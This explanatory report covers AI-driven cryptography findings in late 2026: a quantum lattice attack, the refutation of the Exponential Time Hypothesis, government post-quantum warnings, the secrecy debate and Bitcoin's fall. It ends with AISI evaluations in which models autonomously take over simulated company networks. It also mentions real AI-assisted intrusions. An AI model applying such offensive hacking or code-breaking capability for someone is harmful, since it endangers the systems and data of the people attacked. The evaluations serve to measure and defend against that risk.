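On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. CIRG, the independent panel that assessed the findings, gives the approximate number of steps as:

n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n is the width of a block, k is the rank, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, the number of steps grows like n^(log n). This growth, called quasi-polynomial, is faster than any fixed power of n, such as n^3, but much slower than exponential. Until October 2026, the best known attacks on the lattice problems behind these standards took exponential time, even on a quantum computer. An OpenAI result announced that month led to attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential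 time on ordinary computers. One researcher who reviewed the work before publication told NPR that it was a surprise "as a theoretical matter" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

People had been making progress on related problems. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (September 2026) describes a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a close relative of LWE. The algorithm needs more samples (in effect, noisy equations) than an attacker can get from LWE itself, so it does not threaten encryption.

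### Why a better growth rate can be useless

A method whose running time grows much more slowly as the problem gets larger can still be slower at every size people use. Suppose that, for a problem of size n, a quasi-polynomial method takes 2^((log₂ n)²) steps and an exponential method takes 2^(n/10).

| n | Quasi-polynomial method | Exponential method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^26 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^102 |
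| 4,096 | 2^144 | 2^410 |
| 16,384 | 2^196 | 2^1,638 |

The quasi-polynomial method takes far fewer steps than the exponential one at n = 4,096, but hundreds of billions of times as many at n = 256. The two take the same number of steps when n is just under 1,000.

Every version of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keeps n at 256, so they never get near such a crossing point by increasing n. Their more secure versions increase k instead, and the computation the new attack needs rises very steeply with k. If poly(k) were k^4, for example, it would multiply the exponent of 64 in the table by 16 when k is 2, by 81 when k is 3 and by 256 when k is 4. The true polynomial may be quite different, but this example shows why a result about increasing n has little bearing on standards that increase k.

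Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, initially put more weight on the result. Before the paper came out, he wrote that, if the result was correct, people could no longer consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers, although he expected the attack to be impractical. After reading the paper, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank. Tsai (2026) reproduces this later passage in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

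CIRG estimated how many operations it would take to attack the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few. This figure is a number of operations, not qubits as NPR reported. The designers of ML-KEM-512 intended it to be about as hard to break as 128-bit AES, so the number of operations the new attack needs would have to fall by a factor of more than 2^850 to match older attacks.

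The group expects the attack to improve soon, and had already used AI models to make it more efficient before estimating the resources it would need. Justin Drake, who works on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote on X that history points to "large constants melting", according to the news site The Block. The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048, for example, has fallen by a factor of about 2^18 since 2009. A similar reduction would not make the lattice attack practical. That would require a much better way of dealing with the rank, or a different use of the structure.

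If someone made the attack practical, AI and quantum computing would directly increase each other's risk. The algorithm can only run on a large quantum computer, which would pose little threat to ML-KEM without a better algorithm. The attack currently requires too much computation to add to the danger from either technology.

Encryption that relies on a single wide block is at greater risk from further progress. Many systems for computing on encrypted data use Ring-LWE with n in the thousands or tens of thousands, which puts them in the part of the table where quasi-polynomial growth helps an attacker. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin called for alternative foundations for such systems, "at least as a backup". Neither Anthropic nor CIRG reported a practical attack on these systems.

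### More confidence in unstructured lattices

The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, whose equations do not repeat one another. According to MeriTalk, the four papers show, among other things, how solving one lattice problem can help to solve another. Such a link can be reassuring, because an encryption method is probably hard to break if breaking it would also solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

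Anthropic also reported that its models had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

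Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods, although its long-term confidence in structured lattices has fallen. CIRG advises organisations to choose the highest security level that each application can support, which for these standards means a larger k. It also wants standards bodies to approve more methods based on different mathematics, even if those methods are slower. Otto (2026) notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that NIST has already chosen one, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM.

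### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In a footnote, CIRG distinguishes Anthropic's result from recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use "OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis". If that refutation holds, AI has overturned an assumption that computer scientists had relied on since 1999.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made of conditions such as "x or y or not z". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n steps. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, but the hypothesis is that no method can make this fraction shrink towards zero as n grows for the hardest puzzles. A method that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would refute it, because the fraction would be about a tenth at 1,000 variables and a twentieth at a million,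 and would keep shrinking.

OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had found a method of this general kind. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes the company as saying it had verified the result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Anthropic published its own refutation hours later. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), both companies say their models found the core result on 16 October.

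The Lean check leaves little room for an error in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but the bound is still strong enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, agreed to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They insisted that nobody should treat their participation as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

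Specialists soon began to build on the result, some more cautiously than others. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two companies "claim to refute" it. On 3 December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described the results as claims. CIRG is therefore probably right to call the result a refutation, though some specialists are more cautious.

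The consequences for encryption look small so far. Brunner and colleagues call the new algorithms "slightly subexponential" and argue that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, under which no method can solve the problem in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1, such as 0.99. The original hypothesis is also about the hardest puzzles, whereas encryption needs problems that are hard when a computer generates them at random. Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the result affected encryption, and Tamindir reports that the company had checked and was reasonably confident that it broke nothing. CIRG does not state in its footnote what computing resources the related lattice attacks would need at the sizes in the standards, and it reports in its main text that Anthropic found no improvement in attacks on the standards with ordinary computers.

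### Two claims that fell apart

Lattice encryption has survived more dramatic claims by people. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE without any special structure. If correct, it would have been a greater theoretical advance than Anthropic's, because polynomial growth is slower than quasi-polynomial growth and the method would have applied to unstructured lattices. Other researchers found a flaw, and Chen withdrew the claim within days.

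In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a researcher at Amazon Web Services, posted a draft with a similar claim. Cryptographers took it seriously because an algorithm Simon devised in the 1990s had inspired Shor's algorithm. Simon's new algorithm addressed the dihedral coset problem, in which an attacker must extract a hidden number from many quantum states. Researchers have known since 2004 that a fast enough solution would also solve important lattice problems. The draft applied most directly to plain LWE, so the unstructured methods that cautious organisations prefer, such as FrodoKEM, would have been the most exposed.

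Researchers refuted the claim within the month. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes the attempts to check it. Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, found a gap in a central step and could not repair it. On 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry published a proof that the algorithm itself, and not just Simon's argument for it, could not work.

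Each quantum state comes with a long random label, and Simon's method uses only about the top third of it. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that this part contains almost no information about the secret. An algorithm that uses only this part could guess the secret's last bit only slightly better than chance, and its advantage shrinks roughly as 2^(−n/3). They released Lean code so that others could check the proof. Simon responded in a note on 7 October and posted a revised paper the next day, but the three have not withdrawn their result.

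Even a correct version might have been impractical. The number of quantum states it required grew at least as fast as n^13, which is 10^39 when n is 1,000.

Anthropic's lattice result has better support than either of these claims had when it appeared. The company gave drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and CIRG's assessment, which it calls initial, found no error. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the company also published Lean versions of the main claims. But nobody can test the algorithm by running it, as Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits told the Wall Street Journal, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

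### A week of rumours

Rumours spread before the papers came out. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces them to 25 November, when Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major discoveries in cryptography. Two days later Aaronson described a coming breakthrough that would not endanger any system in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). On 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website without saying what the group was for, which prompted more speculation. He later said the group was independent of Anthropic and his post was not an announcement.

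The paper's title leaked because of an elementary mistake in cryptography. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, wanted to be able to prove later that he had known the title, so he published its hash, a fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original text. But anyone can guess a title and check whether its hash matches. Michael DeBono did this with two AI models' help and found the title before Anthropic's announcement.

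Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency company, called the papers a "nothingburger" that had frightened people for no reason.

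Mumtaz overlooks the theoretical importance of the result, but Kobeissi's criticism is harder to answer. Anthropic had good reason to let cryptographers check the mathematics before publishing it. But once the rumours had spread, it could have said that the work did not threaten any system in use, without revealing how the algorithm worked. Such a statement would have covered the lattice papers but not the separate findings about older encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI announced days later.

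## The December 2026 warnings and the replacement of old encryption

The findings about older encryption came out over four days, first in government warnings that named no company and then in a statement from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has publicly identified the affected methods. Governments and large technology companies still want organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography sooner than planned, and many organisations have barely started.

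### From 2 to 5 December

On Wednesday 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption. These systems handle classified information, intelligence, weapons and military command. The agency cited quantum computing and new discoveries by "Frontier SI companies" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). According to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026), which quotes the press release at length, the NSA did not name a company, an algorithm or a discovery. It put its practical instructions in a separate advisory, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*.

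The same day, the NSA issued a calmer joint statement on recent advances in cryptographic and cybersecurity capabilities. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, co-signed it. The agencies wrote that AI companies' discoveries "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

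Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the agencies in a joint statement, according to HeadTopics' *Bitcoin falls to two-year low*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the companies had received information that they could not yet make public. "Do not ignore this," he said. "Do not underestimate it." Prince has a commercial interest, since Cloudflare sells internet security. Its shares rose 12.5 per cent the next day, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*.

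Many people assumed the NSA was reacting to Anthropic's lattice papers, published two days earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* cited those papers as an example of the advances behind the warning. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter suggested that either the lattice result had worried the NSA or a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to break RSA or Diffie-Hellman.

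On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings. They wrote that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This rules out the lattice papers as the basis for the warning, but it does not show that Carter's other suggestion is right.

The NSA's reference to a "significant threat" and the joint statement's reassurance can both be accurate. The agencies denied a threat that is both immediate and widespread, which is consistent with one that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away. The NSA was also addressing people who must keep some secrets for decades, and for them a distant threat can already be serious.

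### What remains undisclosed

As of 6 December, the companies and the agencies had not said:

- which encryption or signature methods have the weaknesses
- whether an attack would need a quantum computer or could run on an ordinary one
- how much computation an attack would take at the key sizes people use
- whether anyone has broken a realistic key
- whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weaknesses
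- when and how their models found them.

Without these details, it is hard to judge how serious a "weakness" is. Anthropic's findings from July ranged from an attack on a shortened version of AES that was hundreds of times faster than earlier ones but still useless in practice, to an attack on HAWK that led its designers to withdraw the scheme.

The claim that the findings are real has some outside support. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He too said there was no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The two companies had expected to finish replacing their own encryption several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.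 This suggests that they take the matter seriously, since they would be unlikely to accept that much disruption over a minor finding. But the new date does not show how close anyone is to a working attack, because the companies may simply be cautious.

### Breaking old encryption without a quantum computer

Until December 2026, public plans for replacing encryption mostly assumed that a quantum computer would break it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, opens by describing the danger from "large-scale quantum computers". RSA or elliptic-curve encryption could fail before anyone builds such a machine if an AI system finds a fast enough way to break them with ordinary computers.

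The executive chairman of the security company Post-Quantum had raised this possibility in 2025, in TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?*. He cited a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI on ordinary computers might solve many problems people thought required quantum ones. The evidence was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. That comparison is weak because a slightly inaccurate protein shape can still be useful, while a number that almost divides an RSA key is worthless. The article's comparison with chess is better. Grandmasters use chess programs to find moves they would not have considered, and AI could similarly help cryptographers combine ideas from distant fields. The AI would only have to help find an algorithm, which any computer could then run, rather than guess the key itself.

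Better mathematics has weakened encryption before. In 1977 Scientific American printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit RSA key, and Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers with about 1,600 computers factored the key in 1994 after about eight months. Faster computers helped, and so did a better factoring method. RSA remained usable because its users could move to longer keys, but longer keys help only if the new attack becomes much slower as keys grow.

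A mathematical discovery gives less warning than a quantum computer. Outsiders can follow the number of physical qubits and their error rates, which take a company years and a lot of money to improve. An algorithm can be developed within weeks without outsiders seeing any sign of it. It is also much easier to copy. A spy who stole a quantum computer's design would still have to build one, whereas an algorithm for ordinary computers might fit in a few pages and run on rented machines.

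The missing details also determine whether AI and quantum computing make each other more dangerous here. They do if the attacks reduce the size of the quantum computer an attacker needs. If the attacks run on ordinary computers, AI has weakened encryption without any help from quantum computing.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker who plans to collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later must also record the start of the connection, when the two machines agree on a key. The victim's later upgrades do not protect this data, because the attacker already has a copy.

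The value of a recording depends on how long its contents stay sensitive. A one-time login code is useless within minutes. The law firm Skadden (2026) gives intelligence assets, personal health and trade secrets as examples of information already at risk. A spy's identity could get someone killed decades after a government sent it, and a patient cannot change her medical history.

CBS News reports that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere are collecting huge quantities of encrypted data to read later. They cannot keep all internet traffic indefinitely, so an embassy or weapons supplier is a more likely target than an ordinary shopper. Philip Reiner, who runs the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, said that AI companies' discoveries had put data "adversaries have already stolen" on "an even tighter clock".

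### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple test for whether an organisation has started early enough. It uses three periods, all measured in years from today:

x + y > z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the organisation will take to replace its encryption, and z is how long until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y exceeds z, some data will become readable while they are still sensitive.

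Suppose a company's data must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption will take 5 years, and someone will be able to break the old encryption in 8 years. The first two periods add up to 15 years, which is longer than 8. A document that the company sends in year 5, just before it finishes the replacement, must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who recorded it in encrypted form can read it from year 8.

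Even if the company replaced its encryption tonight, some documents it has already sent would be exposed. A document sent one year ago has to stay secret for nine more years, but the attacker will be able to read it in eight. Because the replacement will take five years, everything the company has sent in the past two years or sends in the next five is at risk, a total of seven years of traffic (15 minus 8). Finishing the replacement in three years would reduce the total to five.

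The test also works for signatures. For these, x is zero because an attacker gains nothing by forging a signature on an old connection, but y can be very long. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes the NSA as saying that new cryptography can take "20 years or more" to reach all national security systems.

| Example | Secrecy needed (x) | Replacement time (y) | Shortfall if the break comes in 8 years | Shortfall if it comes in 3 years |
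|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login codes | 0 years | 5 years | None | 2 years |
| Trade secrets | 10 years | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| Signatures on military equipment | 0 years | 20 years | 12 years | 17 years |

The times are illustrative, and z is the hardest to estimate. Planners can compare quantum computing companies' schedules with the machines that exist, but they have no similar way to predict a mathematical discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI say there is no immediate threat to the public. This suggests that z is not zero for most people, but it could still be two years or twenty. An organisation can control only y and, to a lesser extent, x, which it can reduce by deleting data it no longer needs and not sending its most sensitive data over networks.

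### Which deadlines apply

News reports disagree about the American deadline, mostly because different rules cover different systems. In 2022 the NSA set a 2035 target for national security systems (Nextgov, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*, 2022). Skadden summarises the June 2026 order as bringing a 2035 deadline forward to 2030. Cybersecurity Dive reports in more detail that the order requires the White House budget office to set two deadlines for federal agencies' "high-value assets": 31 December 2030 for key establishment and 31 December 2031 for digital signatures. Reports that the whole federal government must finish by 2030 therefore omit the later date for signatures and the limit to high-value assets.

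The Federal Register printed the order as Executive Order 14412, the number the NSA uses, but another copy on the White House website has the number 14409. The two copies have the same title and opening text.

The British dates are also confusing. WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, an Associated Press report, says American and British authorities aim to upgrade by the start of 2031. Infosecurity Magazine gives the NCSC's dates as 2028 for having a plan and 2035 for finishing. The NCSC's timeline has three stages, with the most important systems due by 2031 and the rest by 2035, so the two reports probably refer to different stages.

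| Who | What they have to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new US national security systems | Buy equipment that supports post-quantum methods | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Replace their own encryption | First half of 2027 |
| Large British organisations | Have a plan | 2028 |
| US federal agencies, high-value assets | Replace key agreement | 31 December 2030 |
| US federal agencies, high-value assets | Replace signatures | 31 December 2031 |
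| Large British organisations | Finish | 2035 |

The US government set its 2030 and 2031 deadlines before the December warnings. The companies have not said when they told the government about their findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials took those findings into account. A private business outside these rules has no deadline unless its customers or regulators impose one.

### Why 73 per cent is not nearly finished

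Post-quantum key agreement already protects 73 per cent of human traffic on Cloudflare's network. Adoption was quick because a few companies write the main browsers and run much of the web's infrastructure, so their updates reach billions of people. Most other encryption can't be updated so centrally. Past transitions took 10 to 15 years, according to Dustin Moody, a NIST cryptographer quoted in the Korea Times. Qryptonic (2025), a company that sells post-quantum services, reports that NIST puts the move from an older cipher, Triple DES, to AES at 23 years. That move affected only symmetric encryption, whereas the post-quantum transition requires replacing every public-key method.

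The NSA's advisory sets out six steps, which iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes in detail:

1. List every place where the organisation uses cryptography, including websites, private networks, remote logins, wi-fi, identity cards and software signatures.
2. Move web connections to TLS 1.3, turn on post-quantum settings and remove weak older options.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust, the keys on which all the other certificates depend.
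4. Issue new certificates, and sign software again with the new methods.
5. Install suppliers' updates, and switch off the old settings afterwards.
6. Isolate and monitor any system that cannot take the upgrade.

Moving to TLS 1.3 is often the quickest improvement because an administrator may only have to change a server's settings. Listing everywhere an organisation uses cryptography is much harder. Benjamin Vigouroux of Orange Business told The Korea Times that most organisations do not fully know where they use it and have no dedicated budget for replacing it. Much of it is inside products bought from suppliers. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group estimates that replacing it will cost a total of 2.5 to 5 per cent of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. Even an organisation with the money cannot update a product if the supplier has not written the update or the equipment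 cannot run it.

If an upgraded server still accepts an older encryption method, some connections will use it, and an attacker can record them as before. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security compares the transition to a relay race in which everyone has to carry the baton, because attackers may be able to get unencrypted data from any supplier that has not upgraded.

### Devices that cannot accept a new key

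Old encryption is slowest to replace in equipment whose manufacturer has permanently stored a public key in a chip. Each time the device starts, the chip uses that key to check the signature on the firmware, the basic software that runs the device, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.

An attacker who breaks the signature method can sign malicious firmware that the chip will accept. An update may not fix this, because the chip would still trust the old key and the attacker could sign updates too. The owner may have to replace the chip or the whole device. The NSA warned buyers that equipment without post-quantum protection could create "persistent vulnerabilities and require costly hardware replacement".

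New signatures can also be too large for old hardware. A signature made with ML-DSA-87, the version the NSA requires, takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. A sensor with very little memory may not have room for it. Organisations can lower the risk, though not fix the device itself, by disconnecting it from outside networks or putting a newer device in front of it to handle the encryption.

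The June order gives agencies an extra year to replace digital signatures. Replacing encryption first suits data that attackers are recording now, but not equipment that a government will buy next year and use for two decades.

### Crypto-agility and hybrids

An organisation that replaces RSA with ML-KEM may one day have to replace ML-KEM too. Crypto-agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system that uses it. In an agile design, a separate component signs files for the application, so engineers can change the signature method without changing the application. Each signature has a label that identifies its method, and devices have spare memory and processing power in case a later method needs more.

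Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor said in The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* that organisations also need to know where they use cryptography and have a plan for replacing it. He warned that operators of critical infrastructure may struggle to move fast enough. Agility also brings risks, because a system that supports many methods has more code that can contain mistakes and more old options that someone may forget to disable.

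A hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one, protects data without requiring anyone to react in time. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone breaks an elliptic-curve exchange while the data are still sensitive, and a 5 per cent chance that someone breaks ML-KEM in that time. If the two events are independent, the chance that both are broken is 1 per cent. If the same AI progress is likely to defeat both, the chance could be close to 5 per cent, and the old method would add very little. A well-designed hybrid should still be at least as strong as the stronger of its parts.

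Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended hybrids after the lattice papers came out. The standard hybrids for web connections work only with TLS 1.3, which is another reason to upgrade older servers. The NSA still relies on lattices for national security systems but requires the largest versions, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. These versions are also the least exposed to the kind of attack Anthropic published, because the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of blocks.

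The December findings do not weaken the case for switching to post-quantum methods. RSA and similar methods were already easier for a quantum computer to break, and continuing to use them would be an even worse mistake if the undisclosed weaknesses affect them.

### The fall in Bitcoin

Bitcoin fell by as much as 14 per cent on 3 December, to below $50,800, its lowest price in more than two years. The Straits Times' *Bitcoin hits two-year low as AI, quantum concerns rattle crypto* reported that the urgent tone of the warnings and the lack of detail about private government briefings had unnerved investors. In 12 hours, traders lost more than $2.77 billion in positions that used borrowed money to bet on rising prices. Shares in Strategy, which owns about 4 per cent of all bitcoin, fell by about 15 per cent. QRL, a small cryptocurrency promoted as quantum-resistant, rose 53 per cent.

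The fall in Bitcoin's price is poor evidence of how far code-breaking has advanced. Bitcoin had already lost more than half its value since October 2025, and the analyst Michaël Van de Poppe blamed the latest drop on the strong dollar and high bond yields, according to International Business Times' *Bitcoin Plunges to 28-Month Low Near $52,000*. Few sellers could have known what the AI companies had found, and nobody reported a broken Bitcoin key.

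Some of those offering reassurance were no better informed. James Butterfill of the investment company CoinShares called the sell-off "misplaced hysteria" because breaking Bitcoin's signatures would take more than 1,200 error-corrected qubits. That is a good argument against an imminent quantum attack, but it does not apply to an attack that runs on ordinary computers, and the public does not know whether such an attack exists.

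A bank can order its staff and suppliers to change their encryption, but nobody is in charge of Bitcoin. Developers have to agree on a new signature method, the people who run the network have to adopt it, and each owner then has to move their coins to a new address. Jason Fernandes of the company AdLunam said Bitcoin is "left having to negotiate" an upgrade that banks can mandate. The security company Fireblocks has released a quantum-resistant format for Bitcoin payments, but only as unaudited research code, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

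Owners can already partially protect their coins by moving them to newer addresses that hide the public key. Around the time of the fall, someone did this with 50 bitcoin from each of four wallets that had been inactive since about 2010. The protection lasts only until the owner spends the coins, because the payment reveals the public key. People who have lost their private keys cannot move their coins at all, so Bitcoin's users would have to choose between freezing those coins and leaving them for whoever breaks the keys first.

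### The dispute over secrecy

Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. Nobody can repair a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, and replacing the encryption that depends on it could take more than a decade. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted access to their findings and are withholding their methods, and they have not given a publication date.

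Even naming the affected systems could help attackers. Anthropic's model found its attack on shortened AES only after a researcher pressed it to keep looking, and an attacker who knew that a particular method was flawed would have good reason to be just as persistent. The companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their models to stop customers from using them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

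Secrecy makes it harder for defenders to set priorities. A hospital with money to replace one system this year would like to know whether its patient database or its medical devices are more exposed. Outside cryptographers cannot check the companies' assurance that the post-quantum standards are unaffected, or look for related weaknesses in other methods. The companies that attended the private briefings know more than everyone else, including most of the organisations that have to replace their old encryption. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites the news site Axios on the dilemma of how to warn people without causing panic or helping attackers.

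An episode from the 1970s supports both sides. In 1974, IBM researchers working on the Data Encryption Standard, the predecessor of AES, discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers. They strengthened the new standard against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it around 1990. Secrecy had delayed public knowledge of the method by well over a decade, but during that time other people designed ciphers that the method could break, including a Japanese one called FEAL.

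Secrecy would probably not last as long now. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and their models had reportedly refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day in October. In their joint statement, the companies said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, citing an article by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

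The NSA appears to have wanted tighter control. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The Financial Times described a narrower request to limit such research to small teams working closely with the agency. The companies' statement suggests that they are continuing the research. Close supervision by the NSA would leave the public dependent on an agency that both makes and breaks codes and could benefit if foreign governments kept using a weak method. Its public call for rapid replacement of old encryption is some evidence, though, that it puts defence first in this case.

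Thieves may also get hold of the findings. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments rated both companies at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company can resist ordinary hackers but is vulnerable to the most capable governments. A government that stole one of the models could run it without its safeguards and try to repeat the discoveries. A written description of an attack would be even easier to steal than a model because it is far smaller. Secrecy therefore offers the least protection against the governments most likely to have stored other countries' encrypted traffic.

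The companies could reveal more without publishing their methods. They could let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and report on how urgent they are, as CIRG did with the lattice papers before publication. They could also commit to a publication date, which would give organisations a firm deadline. If an attack is practical, they could prove it by breaking a public test key, as the volunteers did with the 129-digit RSA number. But that would reveal which system was vulnerable, so it would be safest to wait until the most important users had replaced it.

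## Hacking by AI, with and without broken encryption

Someone who stole the companies' findings might gain a new way into other people's systems, but most hackers already have easier ways in. Encryption protects data in transit and in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the data to use it. An intruder on that computer can read whatever its user can read, however strong the encryption is.

### How intruders get in

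Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) summarises break-ins that the company's security staff investigated in 2025. Intruders got in through software flaws in 32 per cent of cases, by deceiving people over the phone in 11 per cent, and by deceptive email in 6 per cent. In a larger survey by the telecoms company Verizon (2026), software flaws accounted for 31 per cent. Stolen passwords and other credentials accounted for 13 per cent, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, and human actions contributed to 62 per cent of breaches. None of these routes requires breaking the mathematics of encryption.

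AI was not the main cause of successful intrusions either. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the vast majority of them to "human and systemic failures". Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploited flaws more on slow repairs than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The average time to install a fix had grown by almost two weeks.

These surveys are a baseline from before the strongest models existed. Verizon's data end in October 2025 (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Since then, separate AI-assisted attacks have hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and the British Department for Work and Pensions, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Some of the department's services were still offline a week after the attack (CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global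 agreement*). Neither The Jakarta Post nor CBS News explains how much of the work AI did.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

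In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for newer models a few weeks later. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it.

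| Model | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

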